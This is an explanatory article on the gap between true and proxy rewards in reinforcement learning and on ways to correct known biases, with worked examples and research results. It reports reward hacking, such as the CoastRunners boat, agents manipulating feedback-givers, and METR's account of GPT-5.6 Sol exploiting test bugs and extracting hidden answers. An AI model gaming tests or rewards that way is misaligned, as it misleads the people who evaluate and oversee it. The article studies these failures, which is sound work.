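# Known, correctable reward bias and unknown proxy misspecification

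## True reward, proxy reward and the error between them

Many machine-learning systems learn from a reward, a score that a formula or a second model gives to their behaviour. Training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. In practice, the reward almost never equals what the designer cares about. Some of its faults are easy to state, such as a fixed bonus for every extra word in an answer. Others remain unknown until a system has driven the score very high. A designer who can write down a fault may be able to remove it, but it is much less clear what a designer can do when they know only that some fault exists.

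The training method is reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and error. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) introduces it with a thermostat that has to hold a room at 70°F. The thermostat gets a reward of 1 whenever the temperature is within two degrees of the target, and 0 otherwise. At first it switches the heater on and off at random, but over many trials it settles on a sensible rule, such as heating whenever the room is below 70°F. A rule that a system uses to choose its behaviour is called a policy. A language model's policy is the probability it assigns to each possible answer to a prompt, and the model usually receives one reward for the whole answer.

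Even the thermostat's reward leaves out the fuel bill, so we need two terms. The true reward is the quantity the designer wants maximised, whether or not anyone can measure it. The proxy reward is the measurable score that training optimises instead. It may be a handwritten formula or a model trained on human judgements. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, call the true reward the "gold" reward and assume that nobody ever observes it.

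### Scores learned from human judgements

No formula exists for a good answer to an arbitrary question, so chatbot developers learn their proxy from people. In Lambert's account, this technique, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human comparisons between pairs of answers and use them to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number. Finally, they train the language model to produce answers that get high numbers from the reward model. RLHF is now only one part of the training that follows pretraining. Another part uses tasks, such as mathematics problems, where a program can check the result. That program is also a proxy whenever its tests omit something the designer wants.

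Most reward models rest on a formula known as the Bradley–Terry model. If two answers to the same prompt have scores r₁ and r₂, the probability that a judge prefers the first is

σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same constant to both doesn't change it. As Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution*, comparisons can therefore determine the true reward only up to a shift that depends on the prompt alone. A reward model that overrates every answer to a prompt by five points still ranks those answers correctly, and training on it leads to the same policy. Errors matter only when they differ between answers to the same prompt.

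### The error term and a worked example

For a prompt x and an answer y, the error term is the proxy reward minus the true reward:

error(x, y) = proxy(x, y) − true(x, y).

A positive error means that the proxy reward is higher than the true reward. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) calls the same difference the "reward gap", and measures how far a policy has gone wrong by averaging the gap's absolute size over the policy's behaviours. A drawback of this average is that it includes the harmless constant. But it shows that the same reward can be accurate for a policy that gives ordinary answers and badly wrong for one that gives strange answers.

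Suppose a model writes two answers to a question. Answer A has a quality of 8 and is 200 words long. Answer B has a quality of 6 and is 500 words long. Quality is the true reward, but the designer uses a score that adds 0.01 to the quality for every word.

| | Quality (true reward) | Words | Length bonus (error term) | Score (proxy reward) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 8 | 200 | 2 | 10 |
| Answer B | 6 | 500 | 5 | 11 |

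B scores one point higher than A, although its true reward is two points lower. The score overrates both answers. Equal errors would not affect the ranking, but the score overrates B by three points more than A, which exceeds the two-point difference in true reward. In general, a proxy ranks the worse of two answers higher when its error on that answer exceeds its error on the better one by more than the difference in true reward. If B had stopped at 399 words, A would have won, even though the bonus would have been just as misguided.

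The numbers in the example are invented, but reward models do have this bias. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) found, in experiments on three datasets, that RLHF relied to a surprising extent on making answers longer. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) still lists length first among the biases it treats, and notes that reward models often give long responses high scores regardless of how helpful they are. Lambert traces the bias to the raters. Many people like long, complete-looking answers, particularly when they judge quickly, and the reward model learns their average taste. The example makes the designer's task look easier than it is because it includes a column for quality, whereas a real designer sees only the word counts and the scores.

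### What happens when a system optimises the score

Optimisation pressure is how strongly training or search selects behaviours for a high proxy reward. The simplest way to apply it is best-of-n selection, in which the model writes n answers, the reward model scores them all, and the user receives the one with the highest score. The model does not change. Suppose the model in the example writes A half the time and B half the time. Drawing more answers then makes the expected outcome worse. With one draw the expected quality is 7. With two draws it drops to 6.5, because B appears at least once in 75% of cases and is selected whenever it appears. With ten draws it is almost exactly 6.

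Reinforcement learning applies the pressure by changing the policy, and it can carry the policy a long way from where it began. Developers therefore usually subtract a KL penalty, a charge that grows as the trained model's probabilities move away from those of the starting model. (KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.) The policy that does best under the penalty has a simple form, which Lamparth and colleagues give as

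new probability of y ∝ old probability of y × e^(proxy(x, y)/β),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. In the example a heavy penalty, β = 10, leaves B with a share of about 52%. At β = 1 the share is 73%, and at β = 0.25 it is 98%. No positive β brings it below half. The penalty holds back the effect of the length bonus, and it would hold back the effect of an accurate score to just the same degree.

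Goodhart's law is the general name for this problem. It is popularly stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". A measure may track a goal closely while nobody acts on it, then stop tracking the goal once people or machines try to increase the measure.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the classic case in reinforcement learning, an agent the company trained on the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. Most players would assume the aim is to finish the race quickly and ahead of the others. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course, but the researchers assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing. The trained boat instead circled in an isolated lagoon, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Despite catching fire, hitting other boats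 and going the wrong way, it scored on average 20% more than human players.

Among people who were trying to win the race, points had presumably been a fair sign of skill. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) formally defines a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true reward over the behaviour of some base policy, such as typical human play. The proxy may diverge from the true reward without limit in situations that the base policy rarely or never reaches. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy did. The boat's behaviour is reward hacking under this definition if the true reward is for finishing the race. The A/B pair on its own falls outside the definition because the worse answer always has the higher score, so the score is negatively correlated with quality even before any selection.

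In the A/B example quality falls from the first step, because the two answers leave nothing good for the score to find. Real proxies usually help at first. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the whole course of the process, and got round the fact that nobody observes the true reward by appointing a substitute. They declared a reward model with 6 billion parameters to be the truth, used it to label 100,000 comparisons, and trained smaller reward models on those labels as proxies. Then they optimised against the proxies and watched both scores. The proxy score kept climbing, while the gold score rose and later fell. For best-of-n selection the gold score fitted the curve

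gold score = d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, α and β are constants that depend on the proxy (this β is unrelated to the penalty strength above), and the starting model scores zero. The curve peaks at d = α/2β. At twice that distance the whole gain has gone. Gao and colleagues chose the formula on data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it up to n = 60,000, so it was a real prediction. The set-up still has an artificial side, since the "truth" was another model, with whatever faults it had taken over from its own human raters.

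The fall in measured gold scores doesn't fit a model in which the proxy is the true reward plus independent noise, with both normally distributed. Under that model, choosing high proxy scores selects partly for true reward and partly for noise, in proportion to their variances. With equal variances, each extra point of proxy reward would bring half a point of true reward on average, so the true reward would rise more slowly than the proxy but would not fall. Gao and colleagues therefore conclude that either the noise broke these assumptions or some other mechanism was at work. A length bonus is one candidate for such a mechanism, because it favours the same kind of answer every time and more selection does not average it away.

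### Restraint and repair

An obvious response is to stop optimizing early. In the same experiments, the KL penalty did little more than that. At any given distance from the starting model, it brought no measurable gain in gold score, though this result may depend on the training settings. Aouad and colleagues have since worked out how far to optimize. In their model, the best achievable gain in true reward grows with the square root of K or of log M, whichever is smaller, where K is the permitted KL divergence and M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. The permitted divergence should therefore grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so ten times as many comparisons justify about 2.3 more units of divergence. Their experiments, with a 70-billion-parameter model as the gold reward and up to 300,000 comparisons, fit the square-root-of-log-M pattern closely.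 But their model assumes that judges make only random mistakes. If raters consistently favour long answers, more comparisons give a more precise estimate of a reward that still includes the length bonus.

A designer also cannot count on finding a proxy whose errors never do harm. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. They proved that when the system may adopt any policy, including policies that choose at random, the only unhackable proxies are those that rank all policies as the true reward does and constant rewards, which give the system nothing to learn from.

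Restraint requires no knowledge of what the error is, but it leaves the error in place and stops the system short of improvements that a better reward would have allowed. Repairing the reward would allow those improvements, but it requires information about the error. In the A/B example the designer has all of it, since the bonus is written in the scoring formula and anyone can count words. OpenAI's researchers had thought the CoastRunners score was a reasonable measure of racing, and could say precisely what was wrong with it only after they had watched the boat go round the lagoon. A developer with a reward model trained on human comparisons may be sure that it contains errors but be unable to name one. When does knowing that a reward is wrong allow it to be repaired?

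## When a reward bias counts as known and correctable

A designer can repair a faulty reward only if they know quite a lot about the fault. A correction is any operation that removes a described error from a reward, for example by subtracting it, inverting it or giving some of the data less weight. An explicit correction can be relied on when five conditions hold:

1. The designer knows the form of the error: which features of a behaviour it depends on, and how.
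2. The designer knows its size, or can estimate it from trusted labels that don't share the error.
3. The distortion is invertible. The score, together with whatever else the designer can observe, still contains the information needed to recover the true reward.
4. The error stays the same when the policy changes.
5. The description holds for every behaviour the optimiser can reach.

An error that meets them is a known correctable bias, because the designer can remove its effect on choices with what they already know.

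The length bonus in the A/B example meets all five. At 0.01 points per word, the designer subtracts 2 points from A's score of 10 and 5 points from B's score of 11, so A wins 8 to 6. The correction stays exact however training changes the length of the answers. If the policy starts writing 10,000-word answers, each one gains 100 points from the bonus and loses the same 100 in the correction.

### Estimating the size of a bias

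When a reward model is trained on human judgements, the designer has to estimate the bonus because it isn't written explicitly into the model. The estimate can be fairly rough if only the ranking matters, as in best-of-n selection. Suppose the designer subtracts c points per word. A beats B as long as c is above about 0.0033, a third of the true value. Now add an answer C with a quality of 9 and a length of 600 words, which give it a score of 15. C should beat A, and it does so only if c is below 0.0125. Any value of c between those limits ranks all three answers correctly.

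Reinforcement learning needs a more accurate correction. Lamparth and colleagues point out that two reward models can rank every pair of answers identically and still produce different policies, because training under a KL penalty responds to the gaps between scores. With c = 0.005, A leads B by half a point instead of two. If the starting model writes A and B equally often and the penalty strength β is 1, the trained model writes B 38% of the time, compared with 12% under an exact correction.

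The obvious way to estimate c is to score a sample of answers and fit a line to the scores against length. Lamparth and colleagues write the standard correction of this type as

corrected(x, y) = proxy(x, y) − g × feature(x, y),

where g is the feature's coefficient in the best linear fit to the proxy reward. They call the sample the audit distribution, meaning the set of behaviours on which the designer measures the reward's errors. The trouble is that g picks up everything that goes along with length, including quality. If each extra word in the sample comes with 0.005 points of real quality on average, the fitted coefficient will be 0.015. Subtracting that leaves A with 7 points and C with 6, so the correction has introduced a mistake that the biased score did not make. A designer with trusted quality labels can avoid this by fitting the error itself, the score minus the label, against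 length. That gives 0.01.

Trusted labels are hard to obtain, but a designer may be able to concentrate them where the errors are. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) deals with programs that check mathematical answers against fixed rules and often reject correct answers because of their format. The method keeps the fast checker and has a small language model review the answers it rejects, to estimate the false-negative rate, which is the share of correct answers that the checker rejects. The paper also notes that language-model judges tend to accept wrong solutions. A judge that does this would make the estimated rate too high, so the method needs a judge that is trustworthy on the cases the checker gets wrong.

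### When the estimate goes out of date

A fixed reward model's error on a given answer never changes, but designers seldom correct errors one answer at a time. Instead, they subtract an average, such as a coefficient or an error rate, which depends on the answers used to calculate it. Lamparth and colleagues make this point about g, which generally takes a different value on the answers a policy gives after training.

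A verifier's error rate can change a lot as the model it judges improves. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on unreliable verifiers, reports on one that judges solutions without a reference answer. The share of wrong answers it rejected fell from 68% to 17% as the model generating them got stronger. A designer who had measured the initial rate would expect about a third of wrong answers to get through, but 83% did. The verifier also rejected 49.0% of correct answers in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest, so no single rate describes this error well. These figures come from fixed sets of outputs, and nobody has yet directly measured how much more often a policy finds exploitable mistakes during reinforcement learning.

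A description of a bias can also fail outside the range the designer checked, even if the underlying error hasn't changed. Suppose a reward model adds 0.01 points per word up to 1,000 words and nothing after that, and the designer has only looked at answers of up to 600 words. A linear description fits every answer in the sample. But on a 3,000-word answer, the real bonus is 10 points and the designer subtracts 30. The correction therefore penalizes the answer by 20 points, even when a long answer is the right one.

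### Random noise and biased learning

Averaging scores from more raters reduces random noise, but not a bias they share, such as a preference for long answers. If each rater's score is off by three points, up or down with equal chance, the average of 100 independent raters will typically be off by only 0.3 points. When a reward model learns from noisy labels, the noise can become a fixed error that nobody has described, because the trained model may make the same mistake every time it scores a given answer. Scoring the answer again then gives the designer no new information.

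According to *Checking the Checkers*, the kind of error matters more in training than how often it occurs. Random errors mostly slow learning down. Some errors recur on certain inputs whatever the policy does, and their damage either builds up slowly or stays limited. The worst errors are those the policy can learn to trigger, which lead to plateaus or collapse. A length bonus is an error of this last kind, since the model controls how much it writes.

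Stuart Armstrong uses "biased" in another sense in *Why we want unbiased learning processes*. He calls the learning process of an agent that has to learn which of several reward functions to maximise biased if the expected probability of a reward function depends on the agent's policy. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) calls such a process "riggable" and gives the example of a child who asks one parent for career advice and adopts whatever goal that parent names. Success as a banker is easier, so the banker's goal is worth 10 points and the doctor's goal 1. If the mother would answer "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can get the easier goal by asking the mother.

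An agent of this sort may accept a guaranteed loss in order to steer the outcome. Suppose the child loses one point for asking the mother, whichever career is right. Asking the father then scores higher by both standards, with 10 points against 9 for a banker and 1 against 0 for a doctor. But a child who wants the highest final reward asks the mother, because that ends in 9 points and asking the father ends in 1.

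If the parents always agree, the choice of parent makes no difference and the child just learns a fact about the world. Armstrong and colleagues call this "uninfluenceable", a stronger property than being unriggable. They illustrate the difference with an agent about to play chess, where a coin toss will decide its colour. Before the toss, the agent can swap the reward for a white win with the reward for a black win. Each reward function still has a 50% chance, so the process is unriggable. But after the swap the agent earns its reward by losing, which is much easier to arrange than winning.

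A reward model that overrates long answers need not be biased in Armstrong's sense, because if developers train it once on a fixed set of comparisons, nothing the policy does later can alter it. The two problems can occur together when people keep giving feedback while the policy learns. Armstrong and colleagues warn that the feedback then becomes a target of optimisation, and an agent could manipulate the people who give it. If that happens, a correction based on earlier measurements may no longer match the error.

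### Errors that need no correction

Some errors are harmless however large they are, such as the same bonus for every answer to a prompt. Tasks with many steps allow a wider family of harmless changes, which Ng, Harada and Russell described in 1999. In these tasks an agent moves between states and collects a reward at each step. It maximises the total, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ^t, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. A potential is a function Φ that assigns a number to each state. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, give the transformation as

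R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where the agent takes action a in state s and arrives in state s′. This is potential-based shaping, and it leaves the set of best policies unchanged whatever the environment's dynamics.

The proof only requires adding up the discounted extra rewards. The potential of each intermediate state enters the sum once on arrival and once, with the opposite sign, on departure. These terms cancel, leaving γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) after T steps. In an endless task with γ below 1 and a bounded potential, the first term shrinks to zero as T grows. The second depends only on the starting state, so the return of every policy from a given start shifts by the same amount.

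Without discounting, potential-based shaping would have given the CoastRunners boat no net reward for going in circles. If three places on a course have potentials of 0, 3 and 5, a boat that travels through them in order gains 3 points and then 2, but loses 5 when it returns to the start. The game's targets instead added points on every circuit and never subtracted any.

Tasks that end need an extra condition. Bahrpeyma (2026) explains in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the term left over at the end must not depend on the agent's actions, and that people usually ensure this by setting the potential of every final state to zero. For a chatbot that gets one reward per answer, this leaves only the prompt's potential, so Lamparth and colleagues treat shaping in this setting as a shift that depends only on the prompt.

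Whether adding a constant to the reward is harmless depends on whether the task can end. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) classes constant shifts as a special case of potential shaping. Setting Φ to −c/(1 − γ) in every state adds c to the reward at each step, which doesn't change the best policy in an endless task. But suppose the agent can either finish a job in 5 steps for 10 points or wander for 100 steps and earn nothing. With one extra point per step and no discounting, finishing earns 15 points and wandering earns 100. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) identifies this risk in rewards learned from human preferences, since the preference data may leave the constant arbitrary even though its value determines whether stopping is worthwhile.

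The effect also appears in experiments on imitation learning, in which an agent gets rewards for behaving like an expert. In *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020), agents whose rewards were always positive failed to learn the task in every environment and continued until the time limit. When an episode could end in several ways, agents with always-negative rewards tended to end it early without succeeding.

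Because a language model writes word by word and decides when to stop, a bonus of 0.01 points per word is a harmful kind of constant shift.

Ng, Harada and Russell also showed that potential-based shaping is the only added reward that is safe in every environment. Bahrpeyma cautions that other additions can be safe when more is known about the task or the form of the signal. The theorem also doesn't cover how quickly a system learns. Bahrpeyma cites experiments by Müller and Kudenko in which adding a constant to the potential improved deep reinforcement learning, although in theory it should have made no difference. A designer who cares only about the best policy can leave a potential-based shaping term in place without knowing the potential.

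### Biases that a designer can describe but not undo

Suppose two answers each cite a source. One source is real, and that answer deserves 8 points. The other is invented, and that answer deserves 3. A rater who cannot look up either source gives both answers 7. The designer may understand this bias, and may even know that 80% of such answers cite real sources, which makes 7 the correct average. But the errors are −1 and +4, and any formula that starts from the rater's score alone must give both answers the same result, so the designer cannot invert the distortion despite knowing the bias.

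A library catalogue would solve the problem by showing the rater whether a cited source exists. Without one, a rating that is correct on average can become wrong when the policy changes. If 60% of the answers come to cite invented sources, the average true reward falls to 5 while the rater still gives 7. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) analyses training with raters who have only partial information, including policies that gain reward by increasing the rater's overestimate.

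A similar difficulty arose outside training in June 2026, when METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that it completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, either by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using strategies that the task disallowed. In one task it packed exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. The estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR scored the attempts that involved cheating.

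| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not reported |

METR was measuring ability, and nobody was training the model on these scores, but the choice of scoring rule plays the same role as a correction. To measure what the model could have done within the rules, METR would need to know whether it would have solved each task honestly. Counting cheating attempts as failures gives the model no credit for tasks it could have solved, while counting them as successes gives it credit for work it did not do. Discarding them is neutral only if the remaining attempts are representative, and it left METR with no data for several informative long tasks. A better detector would not solve this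 problem, because it could not show how the model would have done if it had not cheated. New runs with different instructions might help, since METR believes that prompts and task wording affect how often models cheat, but they would provide new evidence rather than correct the old scores. METR did not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement.

"Known" and "correctable" are therefore separate properties. METR could define the cheating and point to examples, but had no rule for removing its effect. Conversely, a designer can ignore a potential-based term without knowing its values. Decoupled feedback, in which people evaluate an action drawn separately from the one the system carries out, can also cancel some errors whose size nobody has measured.

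## How known biases are removed from a reward

### Subtracting a measured feature

The correction that Lamparth and colleagues describe takes g points off the score for every unit of a feature such as length. Ordinary least squares gives the value of g:

g = covariance(feature, score) / variance(feature).

For the three answers in the running example, the fitted line rises by 0.0104 points per word, close to the true bonus of 0.01.

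| | Quality (true reward) | Words | Score (proxy reward) | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 8 | 200 | 10 | 7.9 |
| Answer B | 6 | 500 | 11 | 5.8 |
| Answer C | 9 | 600 | 15 | 8.8 |

The corrected scores rank the answers correctly and differ from the true quality by less than a quarter of a point. The estimate is slightly too high because the fit also picks up true quality, which happens to rise by 0.0004 points per word in these three answers. A designer with trusted quality labels can avoid this by fitting the errors rather than the scores.

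The precision of g depends on the number of labels. Suppose the labels scatter by about two points around the true quality, and the sampled answers vary in length by about 200 words. With n labels, the standard error of g is roughly 2/(200√n), so 100 labels leave an uncertainty of 0.001 points per word, a tenth of the bonus. For two answers that differ by 400 words, the uncertainty is 0.4 points, which will seldom matter. If training produces answers that differ by 10,000 words, it is 10 points, and reducing it to one point would take 100 times as many labels.

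Features that occur together have to go into the same fit. Imagine that the reward model also adds two points for a bulleted list, and that 20% of 200-word answers contain a list but 80% of 600-word answers do. A fit on length alone then credits part of the list bonus to the words and returns about 0.013 points per word. A 600-word answer without a list loses 7.8 points where it should lose 6. Fitting both features at once,

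error ≈ g₁ × words + g₂ × list,

separates the two bonuses, as long as some long answers lack lists and some short ones have them. It also requires that somebody thought of lists.

### Inverting a table of error rates

Many rewards are verdicts, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. When a checker makes a mistake the error is a whole point up or down, and nothing in the verdict shows which verdicts are mistaken. A designer who knows how often each kind of mistake happens can still make the rewards right on average. Wang, Liu and Li (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, brought this idea over from research on classifiers trained with mislabelled data. Let p be the false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts, and q the false-negative rate, the share of correct answers that it rejects. For verdicts of 1 and 0 their formula comes to

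corrected reward = (observed reward − p) / (1 − p − q).

If the checker has a false positive rate of p and a false negative rate of q, correct answers receive an average reward of 1 − q and wrong answers an average of p. Subtracting p from each reward and then dividing by 1 − p − q changes these averages to 1 and 0. With 10% false positives and 30% false negatives, the divisor is 0.6, so an observed reward of 1 becomes 1.5 and an observed reward of 0 becomes about −0.17.

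| | Contribution of observed 1s | Contribution of observed 0s | Average corrected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 70% × 1.5 = 1.05 | 30% × (−0.17) = −0.05 | 1 |
| Wrong answer | 10% × 1.5 = 0.15 | 90% × (−0.17) = −0.15 | 0 |

The correction makes the reward right on average over many verdicts, but it doesn't make any single verdict more accurate. A wrong answer that the checker accepts now earns 1.5 instead of 1. The correction also increases the variance of the reward, from 0.21 to 0.58 for a correct answer and from 0.09 to 0.25 for a wrong one. Both grow by a factor of 1/0.6², or about 2.8. Wang and colleagues find the same factor in their upper bound on the number of samples that a learning algorithm needs. At error rates of 40% and 40%, the factor is 25. At 50% and 50%, the verdict is random and the formula divides by zero.

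Rewards with more than two levels need a full table C of the probabilities that each true level is observed as each possible level. If R lists the reward levels and C has an inverse, the corrected values are C⁻¹R. For a continuous reward, the designer first divides the range into intervals. Wang and colleagues used 17 intervals for a task of keeping a pendulum upright, so their table had 289 probabilities. Finer intervals lose less detail but leave more probabilities to estimate.

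Wang and colleagues estimate the table without trusted labels. They collect repeated rewards for the same action in the same situation, treat the most common value as the true reward, and count how often the observed rewards differ from it. This works only if the true reward is fixed and the errors vary from one observation to the next. A program that rejects "12/36" because its answer key has "1/3" will reject it every time, so this method would treat the wrong reward as the true one.

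In simulations that met these conditions, the correction greatly improved performance. In one task, CartPole, an agent earns +1 for each step it keeps a pole balanced on a cart, up to 200 steps. The experimenters changed some of these rewards to −1. At a noise rate of 0.7, a deep Q-learning agent scored an average of 17.2 when trained on the noisy rewards, 185.8 when the rewards were corrected using the known noise rates, and 189.3 when the rates were estimated. The constant shift in average reward may explain the difference. When seven in ten rewards are flipped, the average reward per step is −0.4, so an agent does best by letting the pole fall at once. The correction restores the average to +1.

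Results on five Atari games were less consistent. With known noise rates, the average score rose by 70% at a rate of 0.1 and by 120% at 0.3; with estimated rates, it rose by 85% and 81%. But in Seaquest at 0.3, the agent with estimated rates scored 262, while the uncorrected agent scored 409. The team usually trained only three agents per setting, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

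### Correcting the checkers of language models

Language models that train on mathematics problems get their rewards from checkers that sometimes reject correct answers and sometimes accept wrong ones. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* cites an analysis in which over 38% of the answers that a rule-based checker rejected were correct. It also cites work in which language-model judges accepted 35% to 66.8% of wrong answers that opened with a phrase like "Let's solve this problem step by step".

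The 38% is a share of rejected answers, whereas q is a share of correct answers, and the two can differ a good deal. Suppose a checker accepts 400 of 1,000 answers and rejects 600. The paper's method sends a random tenth of the rejected answers, here 60, to a small language model for a second check. If the model judges 15 of them correct, the designer infers that about 150 of the 600 are false negatives. Assuming that the accepted answers are all correct, q is 150 out of 550, or about 27%, compared with 25% for the share of rejected answers that were correct. The method repeats this estimate at every training step to keep up with changes in the policy, and smooths it over time.

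The inversion formula above, called the backward correction, is one of two corrections that use these rates. The other, the forward correction, needs only q. It replaces an observed 1 with q and an observed 0 with q − 1, which are 0.3 and −0.7 at the earlier rates. Correct answers then receive an average reward of 0, and wrong answers receive an average of −0.6.

Why is it enough to know one of the two rates? In policy-gradient training, the usual form of reinforcement learning for language models, each sampled answer changes the model by

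reward(y) × G(y),

where G(y) is the direction in which the model's parameters must move to make the answer y more likely. (In symbols, G is the gradient of the logarithm of the answer's probability.) Averaged over the model's own answers, G is zero, because the probabilities have to sum to one and no model can make everything more likely. Adding the same constant to every reward therefore has no effect on the average update. The forward weights are simply the observed rewards minus the constant 1 − q, and the false-positive rate never enters.

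If the error rates are the same for all answers, the average observed reward is 0.6 times the true reward plus 0.1. The constant drops out of the average update, so the uncorrected reward already pushes the model in the right direction on average, at 60% of full strength. Either correction can then change only how strong the push is relative to the KL penalty and how much individual updates vary. According to an appendix to the paper, the constant has no average effect but still matters in training with finite batches and limits on the size of each update.

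Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common training algorithm, cancels even the change in strength. It samples several answers to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a checker accepts two answers out of eight. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each accepted answer gets a standardised reward of 1.73 and each rejected one gets −0.58. The backward correction changes the original rewards to 1.5 and −0.17. Their average is still 0.25 and their standard deviation is 0.72, so the standardised rewards are again 1.73 and −0.58. To avoid this, the paper's versions of both corrections leave out the division by the standard deviation.

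In the tests with a real rule-based checker, four language models were trained with four kinds of reward. Each score is the percentage of problems a model solved in a single attempt, averaged over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | Rule-based checker | Language-model judge | Checker plus appeals | Appeals plus forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 27.0 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
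| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 49.6 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6 | 15.9 | 8.7 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 29.6 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

The forward correction scored 1.4 to 2.4 points higher than the plain checker. With eight attempts at each problem, two of the four models gained nothing. Simply accepting the verdicts on appeal did worse than the plain checker for three of the models, and using a language model for all the judging did worse for all four.

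A harsher test used artificial noise that varied with the format of an answer. The checker rejected 5% of correct answers in safe formats and 45% in risky ones, and accepted 20% of wrong answers. Without correction, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score fell to 17.6%, below its starting point. It reached 31.2% with the backward correction and 31.9% with the forward one. These gains are hard to attribute to the error rates, because correcting with a single pair of rates only rescales and shifts the rewards, which doesn't undo the noise's effect on the average direction of the update. The corrected runs also handled groups differently from standard GRPO, which may account for part of the improvement.

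*Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) applies a similar correction, first to artificial noise and then to existing reward models, whose error rates it estimates from held-out data. Under light noise, Llama-3.2-1B did better when trained with corrected rewards than with noise-free ones. Accuracy can't fully explain this result, which Wang and colleagues had also seen in some of their games. They guessed that adding noise and then removing its bias makes an agent explore more.

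### Weighting clicks by the chance that anyone saw the result

Search engines learn from clicks, and a missing click is ambiguous. The searcher may have looked at a result and passed over it, or may never have scrolled down that far. Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, correct for this with inverse propensity weighting. The propensity of a position is the probability that a searcher looks at it, and each click counts as

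1 / propensity of the position where the result stood.

Suppose searchers always look at the top result and look at the fifth 20% of the time. Over the same searches, result X gets 30 clicks at the top and result Y gets 10 in fifth place. Dividing each count by the fraction of the time searchers look at that position gives 30/1 = 30 for X and 10/0.2 = 50 for Y, so Y is more relevant.

Joachims and colleagues use these weights to judge a new ranking by the sum of the ranks of its relevant results, where a lower sum is better. With X first and Y second, the weighted sum is 30 × 1 + 50 × 2 = 130. With Y first, it is 50 × 1 + 30 × 2 = 110. Raw clicks would have given 50 with X first and 70 with Y first, which would have kept X on top. On average, the weights give the right sum because the propensity cancels. If a searcher sees a relevant result with probability 0.2 and clicks whenever they see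 it, the result gets an average of one click in five searches, and that click counts five times.

The proof requires every relevant result to have some chance of being seen. If nobody reaches the second page, no weight can make up for the missing clicks there. The propensities must also depend only on what the search engine records. But the designer doesn't need propensities for results that nobody clicked, and needs the rest only up to a common factor, because doubling them all halves every sum and leaves the best ranking unchanged. Random misclicks don't harm the order either, provided that searchers are more likely to click a result they look at when it is relevant.

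A small experiment measures the propensities. In randomly chosen searches, the engine swaps the top result with a lower one. If a result draws clicks in 40% of searches when it is first and 8% when it is fifth, the fifth position has 20% of the top position's propensity, because only the position has changed. Joachims and colleagues ran such swaps for seven days on a search engine for scientific articles, exchanging the top result with one from the first 21 positions. The lowest propensity they found was about 0.12. They then trained a ranking function on about 7,200 ordinary clicks collected over 21 days, and it significantly outperformed the engine's hand-tuned ranking in a live comparison.

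As with error rates, the correction increases variance. Ten clicks vary by chance by about three either way, and the weight raises this to about 16. In the example, Y leads X by 20 weighted clicks with a standard error of about 17, so the lead could easily be due to chance. With a hundred times as much data, the lead would be 2,000 with a standard error of 167. Designers with little data often set a minimum propensity. A minimum of 0.5 would give Y only 20 weighted clicks, which reduces the variance but puts X ahead again.

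In simulations on a collection of web searches with manual relevance ratings, a ranking method that ignored position bias beat the weighted method on small samples. With more clicks, the method that ignored the bias hardly improved, while the weighted method came close to a system trained on all the manual ratings. Underestimating the propensities did more damage than overestimating them, because a propensity that is too low inflates the weight.

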